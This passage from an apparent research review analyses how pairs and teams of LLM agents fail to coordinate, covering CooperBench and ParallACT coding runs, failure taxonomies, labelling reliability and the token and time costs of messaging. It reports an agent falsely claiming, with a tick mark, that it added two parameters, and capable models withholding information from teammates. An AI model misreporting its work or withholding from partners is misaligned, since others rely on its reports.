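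The comparison is not perfectly even, because the single agent could propose a whole route and review it once, while the pair had to agree on each step separately. Some of the loss may come from this rule and not from trouble understanding a partner. Removing the channel would not help here, because an agent with half a map and no messages would have to guess. The experiment therefore measures how well agents communicate when they have to. It supports the coding results on one important point, that a model that can use all the information when it has it may still fail to convey it to a copy of itself.

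Who spoke first also mattered when the researchers paired different models. This led them to design "relay inference", in which a strong model takes the first few turns and a weaker one then takes over. Even a short opening by the stronger model closed much of the performance gap, probably because it gave the weaker model a clear way of describing the maze to copy. A message channel may therefore help more when the first message establishes how the agents will communicate.

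### When agents don't share what they know

A pair can also fail because one agent keeps useful information to itself. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (ICML 2026) tested eight models that were told to maximise the group's revenue and could help teammates at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible group result, while the smaller o3-mini achieved 50%.

To find out why revenue was low, the researchers let a program take over one side of the agents' communication. For example, if revenue rises when a program passes on information for the agents, the agents could use the information but had been failing to share it. If revenue stays low, they were probably struggling with the task itself. Several of the more capable models withheld information, although they gained nothing from doing so.

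The remedies differed too. Explicit communication rules roughly doubled the results of models that struggled with the task, while small rewards for sharing helped models that had withheld information. Both groups had a working message channel throughout, so a team that can exchange messages may still score poorly because its models struggle with the task or because they withhold information, and the right fix depends on which reason applies.

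## What transcripts show about misread intentions

Success rates show that pairs of coding agents do badly even when they can message each other, but not where they fail to convey or understand an intention. To find out, researchers compare the agents' messages with the code they produced.

For an agent's intention to help a teammate, the agent must state it, including the part the teammate needs, and the teammate must read the message in time and take it into account. If the two agree on an action, one of them must then do it, and both must know which one.

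Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed CooperBench runs and assigned each failure a single cause. In 42% of the runs, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist, which the researchers call a failure of expectation. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents communicated badly, for instance by leaving a question unanswered. So in about three quarters of these runs, the failure came after an agent had stated its intention.

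These shares are rough because they stand for only 21, 16 and 13 runs, drawn from roughly 2,700 failures, and chance alone could shift each by more than ten points. There is also no category for ordinary programming errors, although even the best single agent failed more than half of the tasks. The researchers must have either left such runs out or blamed coordination for some of them.

### Plans that nobody states

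The clearest case comes from Pillow, a Python library for handling images. Two agents worked on it without exchanging messages, so neither warned the other about what its code would load. In the combined code, the main image module loaded a drawing module, which needed a part of the main module that Python had not yet loaded. The library crashed as soon as a program imported it.

Agents that talk to each other can still leave out a fact their teammate needs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent that knew what form a username had to take but didn't tell its supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. After several failed logins, the supervisor gave up on the task. The researchers interpret such cases as a collapse of theory of mind, because the agent fails to work out what its teammate needs to know.

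Agents that state a plan early tend to have fewer merge conflicts. In CooperBench, 29.4% of runs with a plan in the first turn ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% of the others. The pattern held at seven of eight difficulty levels, and on the hardest tasks, runs with early plans had 39% fewer conflicts. Pairs that avoided conflicts sent about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3 for pairs that had conflicts. Khatua and colleagues interpret the higher share of questions as a symptom of existing trouble.

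This doesn't prove that the early plan prevents the conflict, since a pair that plans well may also write tidier code. ParallACT comes closer to testing this. Its agents that were told to announce every change did hardly better than those that wrote freely, but many of the announcements may have been read too late to help.

### Exact about where, vague about what

In CooperBench, successful pairs of agents mentioned line numbers an average of 32.6 times per run, compared with 22.5 for other pairs, and they named more files. This precision is partly due to the prompt, in which agents are instructed to give exact line ranges but not to agree on how the finished code should behave.

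One pair worked on a function in Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. The function groups items, such as users by city. The first agent had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, off by default, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city. The second agent had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same line of code, like the two sort orders in the earlier example.

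The agents exchanged ten messages containing more than 3,000 words. They agreed who would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and which option would come first. To avoid a conflict, the second agent wrote both options into its own version, then reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. Nobody corrected the error, and the task failed. One sentence stating the correct default and asking the partner to copy it exactly could have prevented the failure.

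Khatua and colleagues describe this run in two ways. In one passage, the first agent states the correct default and its partner never confirms it. In another, the agents never discuss the value. A reader could reasonably attribute the failure either to the partner not using information it had, as the first account implies, or to a lack of communication.

Another pair worked from different versions of a function. One agent reported that it had renamed `edit_file` to `edit_files` so that the function could handle several files at once. Its partner replied that it would continue with the version it could see, which still had the old name. In the combined program, a list of files reached code that expected one filename, and the command failed. The partner's reply had revealed the mismatch, but neither agent acted on it.

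These mistakes are hard to catch because Git doesn't flag them. In 53% of the failures on ParallACT's complementary tasks, where one agent's code has to work with the other's, the code merged without a conflict but the two agents had used different names, function inputs or data shapes.

### Messages that arrive too late

Mediratta and colleagues tracked when Claude Opus 4.8 sent each message and when the recipient read it. The agents had to run a command to fetch new messages.

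| | Conflicting tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sent its first message before editing | 79% | 88% |
| Messages that the recipient ever read | 67% | 68% |
| Messages read before the recipient's first edit | 21% | 23% |
| Messages that arrived after the recipient had finished | 29% | 27% |

Agents checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work, so even those that sent messages early could read others' messages late. Two agents that start together can each find an empty inbox, announce a plan and begin editing, then learn only when they are done that their plans conflict. The prompt had asked agents to check for messages before deciding on an interface, so better instructions may not be enough to prevent this.

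About a third of the messages were never read, nearly all because they arrived after the recipient had finished. Agents read almost everything that reached them while they were still working, so the figure overstates how much they ignored each other. Some of the late messages were probably harmless, since the last agent to finish has nobody left to report to. The bigger problem is that recipients read about 45% of messages only after they had started editing.

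Delivering messages automatically would help with those, but it doesn't guarantee a reply. In CooperBench, where each message appears in the partner's next prompt, one agent trying to resolve a conflict asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" Its partner never answered, and both continued on their own assumptions. Unless the partner had already finished, the question was in its context.

### Why the two studies judge the messages differently

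Khatua and colleagues describe communication channels "jammed with vague, ill-timed, and inaccurate messages". Mediratta and colleagues also found that messages were ill-timed, but they disagree about the content. On conflicting tasks, 88% of the conversations they studied addressed the code that the two agents shared, and agents reached a concrete agreement in 59% of runs. On complementary tasks, the figures were 76% and 74%.

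Khatua and colleagues studied messages from five older models, while Mediratta and colleagues studied only messages from the newer Opus 4.8, and better models may simply write better messages.

The way messages are delivered also affects what an unanswered question means. When the software puts every message into the partner's prompt, a repeated status report takes up room whether the partner wants it or not. When agents fetch their own messages, they can leave them unread. Mediratta and colleagues say their agents' late reading is the same unresponsiveness that CooperBench found, but a CooperBench agent that failed to answer had usually received the question, so its problem was more likely attention than timing.

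The CooperBench prompt probably added to the clutter in agents' messages by requiring a final status update from every agent. One agent told its partner twice that it had added the same item at lines 72 to 77. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, and roughly a third of those messages were updates.

Finally, the two groups looked for different things. Khatua and colleagues had a model search the conversations for unanswered questions, false claims and repetition, whereas Mediratta and colleagues asked whether agents discussed the right code and agreed on something. Agents can do both and still make false claims, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. Neither group ran the same model with both kinds of delivery, a test that would show how much of the difference comes from the channel.

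### Read and then disregarded

In a task on Outlines, a library that controls the format of a model's output, one agent was adding a pattern for GUIDs, long identifiers that this task required to be in curly brackets. The agent warned its partner, partly in capitals, that copying the pattern into the other branch would create a merge conflict. The partner answered that it would add the complete section, including "your guid type". The merged code kept the partner's copy, which lacked the brackets, and the tests failed.

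Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that training is partly to blame for such cases. Developers train models to be wary of claims they cannot check, which makes sense when a user might be lying. But agents working in separate copies of the code cannot check each other's claims, so they have to trust them. The GUID exchange doesn't fit this hypothesis very well, because the partner showed no sign of doubting the warning. It seems to have had its own plan for preventing the conflict, which was to write both agents' parts itself.

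The Jinja agent did the same thing. If each agent includes a copy of the other's work to protect the merge, any small difference between the copies causes the merge problem both were trying to avoid. Two identical agents collide in a similar way when each predicts the other's choice of ball.

Telling agents to defer to every message would be a mistake. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed medical questions, financial problems, code and other tasks over several rounds. Many failures appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers, when they agreed too soon or dropped a correct answer because most of the others disagreed. A teammate is a good authority on what it is about to do, but its opinion on a medical question may be wrong, so agents probably need to treat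 statements of intention differently from opinions.

### Agreed but not carried out

One CooperBench agent promised to add "BOTH parameters", `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, to code that its partner's feature also needed. It later reported, with a tick, that it had done so. The merged code contained only `fallback_processor`, and the tests crashed because `max_batch_size` was missing. The partner couldn't check the claim because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code.

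Here the partner trusted too much, whereas Khatua and colleagues' hypothesis about training would predict too little trust. They recommend messages that a partner can verify, such as ones that quote the exact line of code. *AECP* (2026) presents a communication method that records each agent's commitments and checks its code against them, so agents don't have to rely on a tick mark.

Merging can also remove an agent's work. In another pair, one agent added functions for registering filters, while the other rewrote the code around them. Git merged the two versions without reporting conflicts, but the functions were missing from the result. To establish that an agent broke its promise, a researcher therefore has to check the agent's own version of the code, not just the merged version.

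The Opus agents in ParallACT often tried to keep their promises and failed anyway. On conflicting tasks, 61% of the runs with a concrete agreement still produced a merge conflict, and only 19% of those runs succeeded. The agents would agree on a design and then both edit the same function, or one would copy the other's approach. Git compares text, so it reports a conflict even if two versions do the same thing but differ in variable names or quotation marks.

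Runs with an agreement still passed more often than runs without one, by 36% to 24% on conflicting tasks and 75% to 57% on complementary ones. The gap is larger on complementary tasks, where agents write different pieces that have to fit together, because a function's name is then most of what they need to agree on. On conflicting tasks, both agents have to change the same lines, so they also have to decide who will edit them.

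### Left to the other agent

Two agents can each assume that the other will write a piece of code. In one CooperBench task on filters for prompts, the first agent promised to leave a comment marking where its partner should insert code. The partner replied that, given this plan, it hadn't changed those methods and would connect its filters in another way. Neither agent added the code at the marked place, and the combined program rejected the new option, `conditional_filters`, when the tests used it. The first agent had also ignored an instruction, because the researchers' prompt forbids such markers.

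Mediratta and colleagues saw the same pattern in runs where agents had agreed on a correct design. Sometimes each agent left the merging to the other, and sometimes both avoided the disputed code.

Naming an owner should prevent this. When pairs knew each other's requirements, they gave one agent the disputed code in 85% of their conversations on conflicting tasks. Merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with a named owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one.

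The last comparison is weaker than it sounds. It covers only 48 runs, so the percentages correspond to about 25 passes out of 41 with an owner and two out of seven without. A gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in eight. Besides the partner's requirement, agents in this condition also got a notice that their changes would be merged and that both requirements had to hold afterwards, and a command that waits up to 90 seconds for a message. The ordinary messaging prompts included none of this. An agent that can wait for an answer has a much better chance of settling who owns a line before it starts editing.

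Successful CooperBench pairs also agreed explicitly on how to divide the work. Either both agents confirmed the split, or one offered complete plans and the other picked one. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) builds ownership into the software. Agents record temporary claims, called leases, in a shared log, which cut duplicate and conflicting work to near zero. Neither the leases nor the shared log was enough alone. But the software doesn't enforce the leases, and the paper has not yet measured how often agents ignore them.

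### What agents read into a colleague's edits

An agent can misread an intention without receiving any message. When ParallACT agents worked in turn, some saw only the current code, and others could also see a history of the earlier agent's edits. The history doubled the rate of overwriting, from 15% to 30% of handovers, although Mediratta and colleagues had expected it to help agents preserve each other's work. They count a handover as an overwrite if the second agent removes at least half of the lines the first one has just added.

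The second agent didn't know the first agent's requirement. When it could see the history, it often compared its colleague's edits with its own requirement, found that they didn't meet it, and replaced them as a failed attempt at the same job. Without the history, it sometimes took the same lines for existing behaviour and built on them. The transcripts suggest that knowing a colleague had written the code led the agent to guess that the colleague shared its goal.

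When agents took more than one turn each, the history also made it easier to undo a colleague's changes. An agent restored lines that the other had removed in 39% of runs with the history, compared with 15% without it. Agents used Git commands that bring back an earlier version in 31% of these cases with the history and 7% without it.

Overwriting hurt the first agent's requirement, which passed in 37% of runs with an overwrite and 73% of runs without one. Joint success was 26% with an overwrite and 55% without. The second agent's requirement did about equally well either way, so that agent had little reason to notice a problem. The measure compares text, so it would also count cases where the second agent rewrote the same behaviour in different words. This may be why the history had only a modest effect on overall success.

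This result makes it look less likely that agents disregard partners because they can't verify the partners' claims, as Khatua and colleagues suggest. The second agent could inspect every line but still didn't know what the lines were for.

### Earlier and broader lists of failures

*Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists six kinds of ineffective message from teams that did simulated housework, including duplicated messages, repeated commands and ignored requests. Most of the agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When one agent asked whether its teammate had found anything in the living room, the teammate answered that it hadn't explored the bathroom yet.

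The other three kinds concern who does what. One agent told a teammate that it would check the dishwasher, stove and microwave for wine, and told another that it would search the bedroom and bathroom, so the two teammates held different beliefs about what it would do. In another exchange, an agent asked a second to continue checking the kitchen cabinets, and the second asked a third to do it. The last kind, conflicting commands, arises when two agents give orders to a third, so transcripts from pairs of coding agents cannot show how common it is.

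Guo and colleagues didn't count how often each kind occurred, but they tested designating a leader as a remedy. Teams of three GPT-3.5 agents with a leader finished in about 10% fewer steps. GPT-4 teams improved by 5%, which could be due to chance. Teams with a human leader did better still.

Cemri and colleagues looked more broadly, examining 1,642 transcripts from seven widely used frameworks for building agent teams and sorting the failures into 14 modes. The shares below are percentages of all the failures they found, since one transcript can contain several.

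| Category | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the agent's role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation's history | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
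| | Withholding information | 0.9% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Checking the work | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

Not asking, withholding and ignoring are the only ones of these modes that clearly describe an intention or fact failing to reach a teammate, and together they make up about a tenth of the failures. Reasoning one way and acting another resembles a broken promise, though the agent may never have told anyone its reasoning. Disobeying a role, which includes the role flipping seen in CAMEL, was rare.

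Misread intentions therefore look like a small problem here and the main problem in CooperBench, largely because the teams differ. Most of Cemri and colleagues' teams had assigned roles and worked in one shared process, so an agent rarely had to guess what the others were doing. The teams also ran mostly on models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. About a fifth of the failures in the table are repeated steps, lost history or restarted conversations, which depend on a shared process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which covers agents that hold private information, found no counterpart to these failures among agents that each keep their own context.

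### How reliable the labels are

Most of these rates depend on a person or a model judging why something went wrong. Researchers measure agreement between judges using kappa, a statistic that is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Cemri and colleagues' human readers reached 0.88 on 15 transcripts, and OpenAI's o1, which labelled the rest, reached 0.77 against human labels.

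Larger checks on similar material found less agreement. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failures of agent teams. All three chose the same set of categories in 52% of cases (kappa 0.57) and the same step where the run went wrong in 74%. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had properly established the facts they needed to share, with a kappa of 0.40. Readers can often agree on where a run failed without agreeing on the cause, so CooperBench's shares of causes (42, 32 and 26%) may depend on who did the labelling.

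Khatua and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failed runs by symptom, such as duplicated work or an unanswered question, and people agreed with its labels in 48 of 50 cases. The researchers assigned the causes by hand and did not report how well separate readers agreed on them. Some of the runs GPT-5 labelled were its own, and its input showed that the tests had failed, which could bias it toward finding a mistake in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the ParallACT conversations without being shown how each run ended. Its kappa against a human reader was 0.67, measured on only 30 conversations.

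The rules given to a judge can also hide some failures. GPT-5 could label a problem a coordination failure only if it found evidence in the conversation, and otherwise had to label it a programming error. This rule helps prevent the judge from inferring too much from bad code, but an agent that never states its plan leaves little to quote. Agents may therefore fail to share their plans more often than the labels suggest.

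Tests can answer part of the question without a judge. Mediratta and colleagues ran each agent's code separately and found that in 58% of failed parallel runs on conflicting tasks, both halves passed their own tests but no way of combining them worked. Nearly all of these runs had a merge conflict. When a single agent was given both requirements, 92% of its failures came from code that didn't do what the tests required. This contrast suggests that pairs fail for different reasons than single agents do, but it doesn't show which step in the conversation was responsible.

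Most of the evidence also comes only from failed runs. Successful runs may include broken promises that turned out not to matter, and the 50 CooperBench transcripts cannot show how often that happens. The ParallACT comparisons of runs with and without an agreement are better in this respect, although pairs that reached agreement may have had easier tasks.

Both benchmarks use tasks in which agents were likely to clash, so their rates also don't show how often intentions conflict in ordinary projects. Studying the finished work of real projects wouldn't fully show this either, because *Before the Pull Request* found that several kinds of coordination failure don't appear in the record of proposed changes.

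## What talking and inferring cost in tokens and time

Developers pay for every message their agents write, including those that arrive too late to help. Inferring a teammate's plan also uses tokens, because the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Which approach is cheaper depends mainly on how many times the agents have to read and write.

### The price of a discussion

Suppose *n* agents discuss a plan for *R* rounds, and each agent speaks once per round and writes *m* tokens. Before each turn, the speaker reads its base prompt of *P* tokens, which contains its instructions and the state of the task, and all the messages so far. The discussion takes *nR* turns, so the agents write *nRm* tokens. The opening speaker has no messages to read, the next has one, and the last has *nR* − 1, which adds up to *nR*(*nR* − 1)/2. In total, the agents read

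*nRP* + *m* × *nR*(*nR* − 1)/2

tokens. The part that comes from messages grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so twice as many agents read about four times as many message tokens.

If four agents talk for three rounds, with messages of 200 tokens and base prompts of 2,000, they write 2,400 tokens over 12 turns. They read 37,200 tokens, of which 24,000 are base prompts and 13,200 are earlier messages. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, and the company's other current models have the same ratio. If a token read counts as one unit and a token written as five, the discussion uses 49,200 units, which cost about 20 cents with Opus 5.5.

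If the four agents stay silent, each reads its base prompt once and writes 400 tokens of reasoning about what the others will do. This takes 4 × (2,000 + 5 × 400) = 16,000 units, about a third as much as the discussion. With eight agents, the discussion takes 127,200 units and the inference takes 32,000, about a quarter as much.

The discussion figures are a little low because each of the four agents still has to read the whole conversation before it acts, which adds 17,600 units. If the agents also reason for 400 tokens before every message, that adds another 24,000. But three rounds is a lot of discussion. A single round uses 13,200 units across the four agents, which is less than inferring once.

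### Text the agents have already read

Much of what agents read in a discussion is text they have already read. When a language model reads a token, it computes numbers, called keys and values, that it needs for processing later tokens. Prompt caching stores these numbers so the model doesn't have to recompute them on the next call. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour. Reading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price on most models and as little as a fortieth on some newer ones. If an agent waits more than five minutes for a reply, its operator may have to pay for its whole context again.

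In the four-agent discussion, 21,600 of the 37,200 tokens are text that the same agent has already read. If each agent has its own cache, and reading from it costs a tenth of the normal price, the cost of the discussion falls from 49,200 to 33,660 units, which is still twice the cost of inferring once.

Caching does little to slow the growth in cost with team size. It makes rereading cheap, but every agent still has to read each new message once at full price, and a larger team has more messages and more readers. Going from four agents to eight triples the text that agents read for the first time, from 15,600 to 47,200 tokens, and the eight-agent discussion costs 88,600 units with caching.

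### When inferring stops being cheap

A team can discuss a plan once and then follow it, while agents that infer each other's plans may have to do so at every step. In the four-agent example, inferring costs 8,000 units per step on top of what the agents would read anyway. Agents that talk must each reread 2,400 tokens of old messages at every later step. At full price, this costs 9,600 units per step, so the discussion never pays for itself. With caching it costs 960, which saves 7,040 units per step compared with inferring. The discussion costs 33,660 units, but 10,000 of those are for reading the base prompts for the first time, which the inferring agents also have to do. The savings cover the other 23,660 by the fourth step, provided the plan is still good by then.

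Inference also gets more expensive if an agent reasons about each teammate separately. With 400 tokens per teammate, the cost rises with the square of the team's size, like that of a discussion:

| What the team does | Four agents | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses for three rounds | 49,200 | 127,200 |
| Discusses for three rounds, with caching | 33,660 | 88,600 |
| Discusses for one round | 13,200 | 29,600 |
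| Infers once, 400 tokens per agent | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Infers once, 400 tokens per teammate | 32,000 | 128,000 |

For eight agents, thinking about every teammate takes as many tokens as three rounds of talk. In the 100-agent fishing game, agents that tried to predict nearly everyone wrote answers too long to use.

When an agent guesses wrong, the team uses additional units redoing the work. A single Opus 4.8 agent in Mediratta and colleagues' ParallACT benchmark used about 198,000 units on an average conflicting task. The four agents save 17,660 units by inferring once instead of holding the discussion with caching. If a misunderstanding means redoing a job of that size, the saving disappears once inference goes wrong about nine percentage points more often than talking does. In tasks where a collision wastes one step, as with the coloured balls, inference can be wrong much more often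 and still use fewer units than talking.

### Waiting for a turn

Agents in a discussion have to wait for each other if each is to answer what the others have written. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, twelve messages of 200 tokens take 48 seconds, and the 24 messages of an eight-agent team take 96. Agents that infer each other's intentions can work at the same time, so if each writes 400 tokens of reasoning, a team of any size finishes in eight seconds. But if each agent in a team of eight writes 400 tokens about each of its seven teammates in turn, the team needs 56 seconds.

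A team can finish its discussion sooner by having all agents write at once in each round. Three rounds then take 12 seconds, even with eight agents. The four agents read 33,600 tokens instead of 37,200, so the saving is mostly in time. But the agents write without seeing each other's latest messages, so identical agents may make the same proposal and then withdraw it together.

*Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of coordinating up to eight robot arms in RoCo's simulator. With eight arms, each decision took 8.1 seconds when the arms talked in RoCo's style, and 13.4 seconds when they talked through AutoGen, a widely used library for agent conversations. A single language model that received all the arms' observations and planned for all of them took 0.55 seconds.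 When each arm chose its own action and sent a short report to a central program, a decision took 13 to 18 milliseconds, regardless of the number of arms.

The last figure is so low partly because the arms didn't write anything. The program that runs each arm lists its available actions and the model scores them, so the test doesn't compare talking with silent reasoning in words. All the arms ran on small models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models would be slower, probably most of all in the conversations.

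Wan, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Embodied Systems*, ran 14 agent systems, most of them teams, and found that a single long task took 18 minutes with CoELA, 21 with MindAgent and 23 with COMBO, even on desktop graphics processors. Language-model planning and communication accounted for most of the delay. Adding agents increased the communication overhead in teams without a central planner and made teams with a central planner less successful.

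Silent reasoning can also be slow, and in tests of *REVECA* (2024) it delayed the team more than talking did. In this system for cooperating agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, an agent took 5.3 seconds to judge which information was relevant, 8.1 to plan and 6.2 to check the plan, almost 20 seconds in total. Each step took about one second when the model answered without reasoning step by step. Messages took about the same time in both versions because the agents never reasoned before writing them.

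Many simulators stop the clock while the model computes, which hides the delay. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) converted computing time into simulated time, so the surroundings kept changing while the agent thought. This substantially changed how well agents did. Their remedy was an agent that reacts by reflex while a language model reviews the decision in the background and corrects it later.

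*LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes a similar split in an agent that played a video game with a person. The agent combined a small, fast model with a larger, slower one, and took 1.07 seconds to turn a spoken or typed command into a plan of action. Versions with only the fast part or only the slow part took 2.30 and 4.16 seconds, respectively. In a fast game, the situation that prompted the command may be gone after a delay of two to four seconds.

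### What pairs of coding agents spent

Mediratta and colleagues measured their coding agents' token use in almost the same units as above, counting a token read from the cache as 0.1, a token written as five and any other token as one. They compared each team with a single agent given both requirements. The table gives their results for Opus 4.8, where cost per success is the cost divided by joint success.

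| How the agents worked | Cost, conflicting | Per success | Cost, complementary | Per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 1.00 | 1.6 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 1.18 | 2.2 | 1.12 | 1.5 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 1.17 | 7.3 | 1.14 | 2.0 |
| In parallel, aware but silent | 1.14 | 4.4 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Free messages in a shared file | 1.42 | 7.1 | 1.43 | 2.3 |
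| Announced plans in private inboxes | 2.23 | 7.0 | 1.39 | 1.8 |
| Messages plus the partner's requirement | 2.74 | 4.9 | 1.31 | 1.6 |

A cost per success of 7.1 means a developer who kept running messaging pairs until one succeeded would use, on average, the equivalent of about seven single-agent runs. This assumes every attempt has the same chance of success, but the same pair would probably fail some tasks every time. The developer would also need tests to recognise a success.

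On conflicting tasks, messages increased the tokens used per attempt by about the same proportion as they increased the chance of success, so messaging pairs and unaware pairs used nearly the same number of tokens per success. Aware but silent pairs seem to have used fewer tokens per success, but they succeeded 13 times to the messaging pairs' ten, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in token use is much more certain, with messaging pairs using 25% more tokens than aware but silent pairs.

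Messaging pairs used about 281,000 units per task and silent pairs about 225,000, mostly because messaging pairs reread more cached text. Rereading accounted for about 36,000 of the 56,000 extra units, and writing for 17,000. Each command to send or fetch messages probably meant another call to the model, and the agent rereads its whole context with each call. Without the discount for cached text, the messaging pairs would have used about 1.4 million units per task, five times their actual use.

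Working in turn cost 1.18 on conflicting tasks, almost the same as working in parallel without messages, and succeeded more than three times as often. Giving each agent two turns raised the cost to 1.88 without raising success. The second agent also has to wait for the first, so if both take equally long, the job takes twice as long as it would in parallel. With a hundred agents, the last would have to wait for 99 others, so Mediratta and colleagues consider this arrangement impractical for large organisations.

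Knowing the partner's requirement made messages more effective, but on conflicting tasks, pairs with this knowledge still cost 2.74 times as much as the single agent.

Messages look slightly better in the six set-ups with open models. On complementary tasks, free messages raised the average cost from 1.04 to 1.18 single-agent runs and success from 58% to 66%. Each additional success therefore took about 1.8 single-agent runs, which may be worthwhile. On conflicting tasks, the average cost rose from 0.99 to 1.30 and success from 19% to 24%, or about six single-agent runs per additional success.

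With Opus on conflicting tasks, an orchestrator that handed the work to subagents used 1.58 times as many tokens as a single agent. With the open models it used 0.66 times as many on average, and with OpenAI's Codex program the ratio was as low as 0.26. That is implausibly low for two subagents doing the whole job, so the counts may have missed some of the subagents' tokens.

Giving agents the tests saved more than letting them send messages. With the tests, a single Opus agent cost 0.74 on conflicting tasks and almost always succeeded, perhaps because it could use the tests to decide when to stop. Silent pairs with tests cost 0.77, or two single-agent runs per success, well below the cost of any pair that sent messages. In ordinary projects, however, someone has to write the tests first.

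### Fewer and shorter messages

Cutting the number of turns in a conversation saves more than shortening the messages. If the four agents in the example write 30 tokens per message instead of 200, the discussion still uses 27,780 units, because the agents keep rereading their base prompts. If they write 200-token messages but stop after one round, it uses 13,200.

Letting agents decide whether to speak can also save less than it seems if they draft the message first, as in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*. Writing a 200-token draft costs 1,000 units even if the agent never sends it, while sending it to a single partner would add only 200 units for the first reading and 20 per step for rereading it from the cache.

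A team can also save tokens by having fewer links between agents. Suppose each of the four agents sends one 200-token report to an orchestrator, which has its own base prompt and answers each agent with a 200-token assignment. This comes to 18,800 units, or 35,600 with eight agents. The total grows linearly with the number of agents because no agent reads the others' reports. However, every agent depends on the orchestrator, which can still write a poor brief.

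The central program that Yang and colleagues tested has fewer links and much shorter messages. Each arm reports its chosen action in a fixed format, along with the objects and places it needs to itself, the arms that must move at the same time, and any condition that another arm must maintain, such as holding a cabinet door open. The program removes actions that clash and tells those arms to stop or wait. If two arms need the same place, it gives priority to the one moving an object to its final position, then to the one whose object has less far to go. If they are still tied, the arm with the lower number goes first. This prearranged tie-break lets identical agents do different things.

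These reports state intentions but are not explicit dialogue. The arms sent 43 bytes per run, compared with 3,147 for RoCo-style conversations and 3,911 for AutoGen. Success rates were 64%, 58% and 70% respectively, too close to rank the methods with much confidence. A conventional scheduler with no language model had the highest success rate, 73%, and used 84 bytes, so the case for giving every arm its own language model is weak on this task.

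The fixed format had a clearer advantage in mixed teams. As Yang and colleagues widened the gap between the arms' models, AutoGen teams' success rate fell from 73% to 57% and RoCo-style teams' fell from 63% to 53%, while teams with structured reports stayed at about 67%. A weak model can fill in a form even if it would write a confusing message.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that longer conversations give poor returns, since six rounds used five times as many message tokens as one round but raised success only from 44% to 63%. I would let conversations run longer than this suggests.

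Success had already reached 62% after four rounds, so most of the talk until then was useful, and only the last two rounds were nearly useless.

Agents using a fixed format can express only what its designer thought of. This suits robot arms, which clash mainly over places, objects and timing. Coding agents could use a similar form to claim lines 1161 to 1230, but the pair that worked on Jinja agreed on the lines and failed over the default value of `case_sensitive`. A form would have helped them only if it had a field for default values.

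### Passing activations instead of text

Writing messages is slow and takes a lot of computation because a model produces them one token at a time, and the recipient then has to turn the tokens back into numbers. Several groups therefore let models exchange the numbers directly. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, sorts them by whether the sender passes on embeddings (which represent single tokens), hidden states (which the model computes at each layer), or the key-value cache (which prompt caching also uses).

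In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) have one model send another a hidden state, which they call an activation, instead of a written message. Model A processes its prompt up to an intermediate layer, the 26th in most of their tests, and stops. Model B processes a different prompt up to the same layer. The program replaces B's activation for the last token with A's, and B continues from there and writes its answer.

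In one test, model A read that Alice was at the Acropolis of Athens, and model B had to name the country she was in. Both models were Llama 3.1 8B. B was right 2% of the time without any communication, 77% with a text message from A and 83% with A's activation. A single model given both prompts scored 86%. Ramesh and Li chose the layer partly by its results on this test and one other, which somewhat favors the method. On seven sets of reasoning questions, passing activations scored higher than a two-round text debate on five, tied on one and scored lower on a set of school mathematics problems (64% against 75%).

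They estimate that the method needs less than a quarter of the computation that text does. However, their formulas assume that a model processes its whole prompt again for every token it writes, which real systems avoid by keeping a cache, so the reduction in practice is probably smaller. The method also sends more data than text does. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers and takes about 8,000 bytes at two bytes each, while a 200-token message takes about 800 bytes. This hardly matters between two models in one data centre, but it would matter for robots that share a slow radio link.

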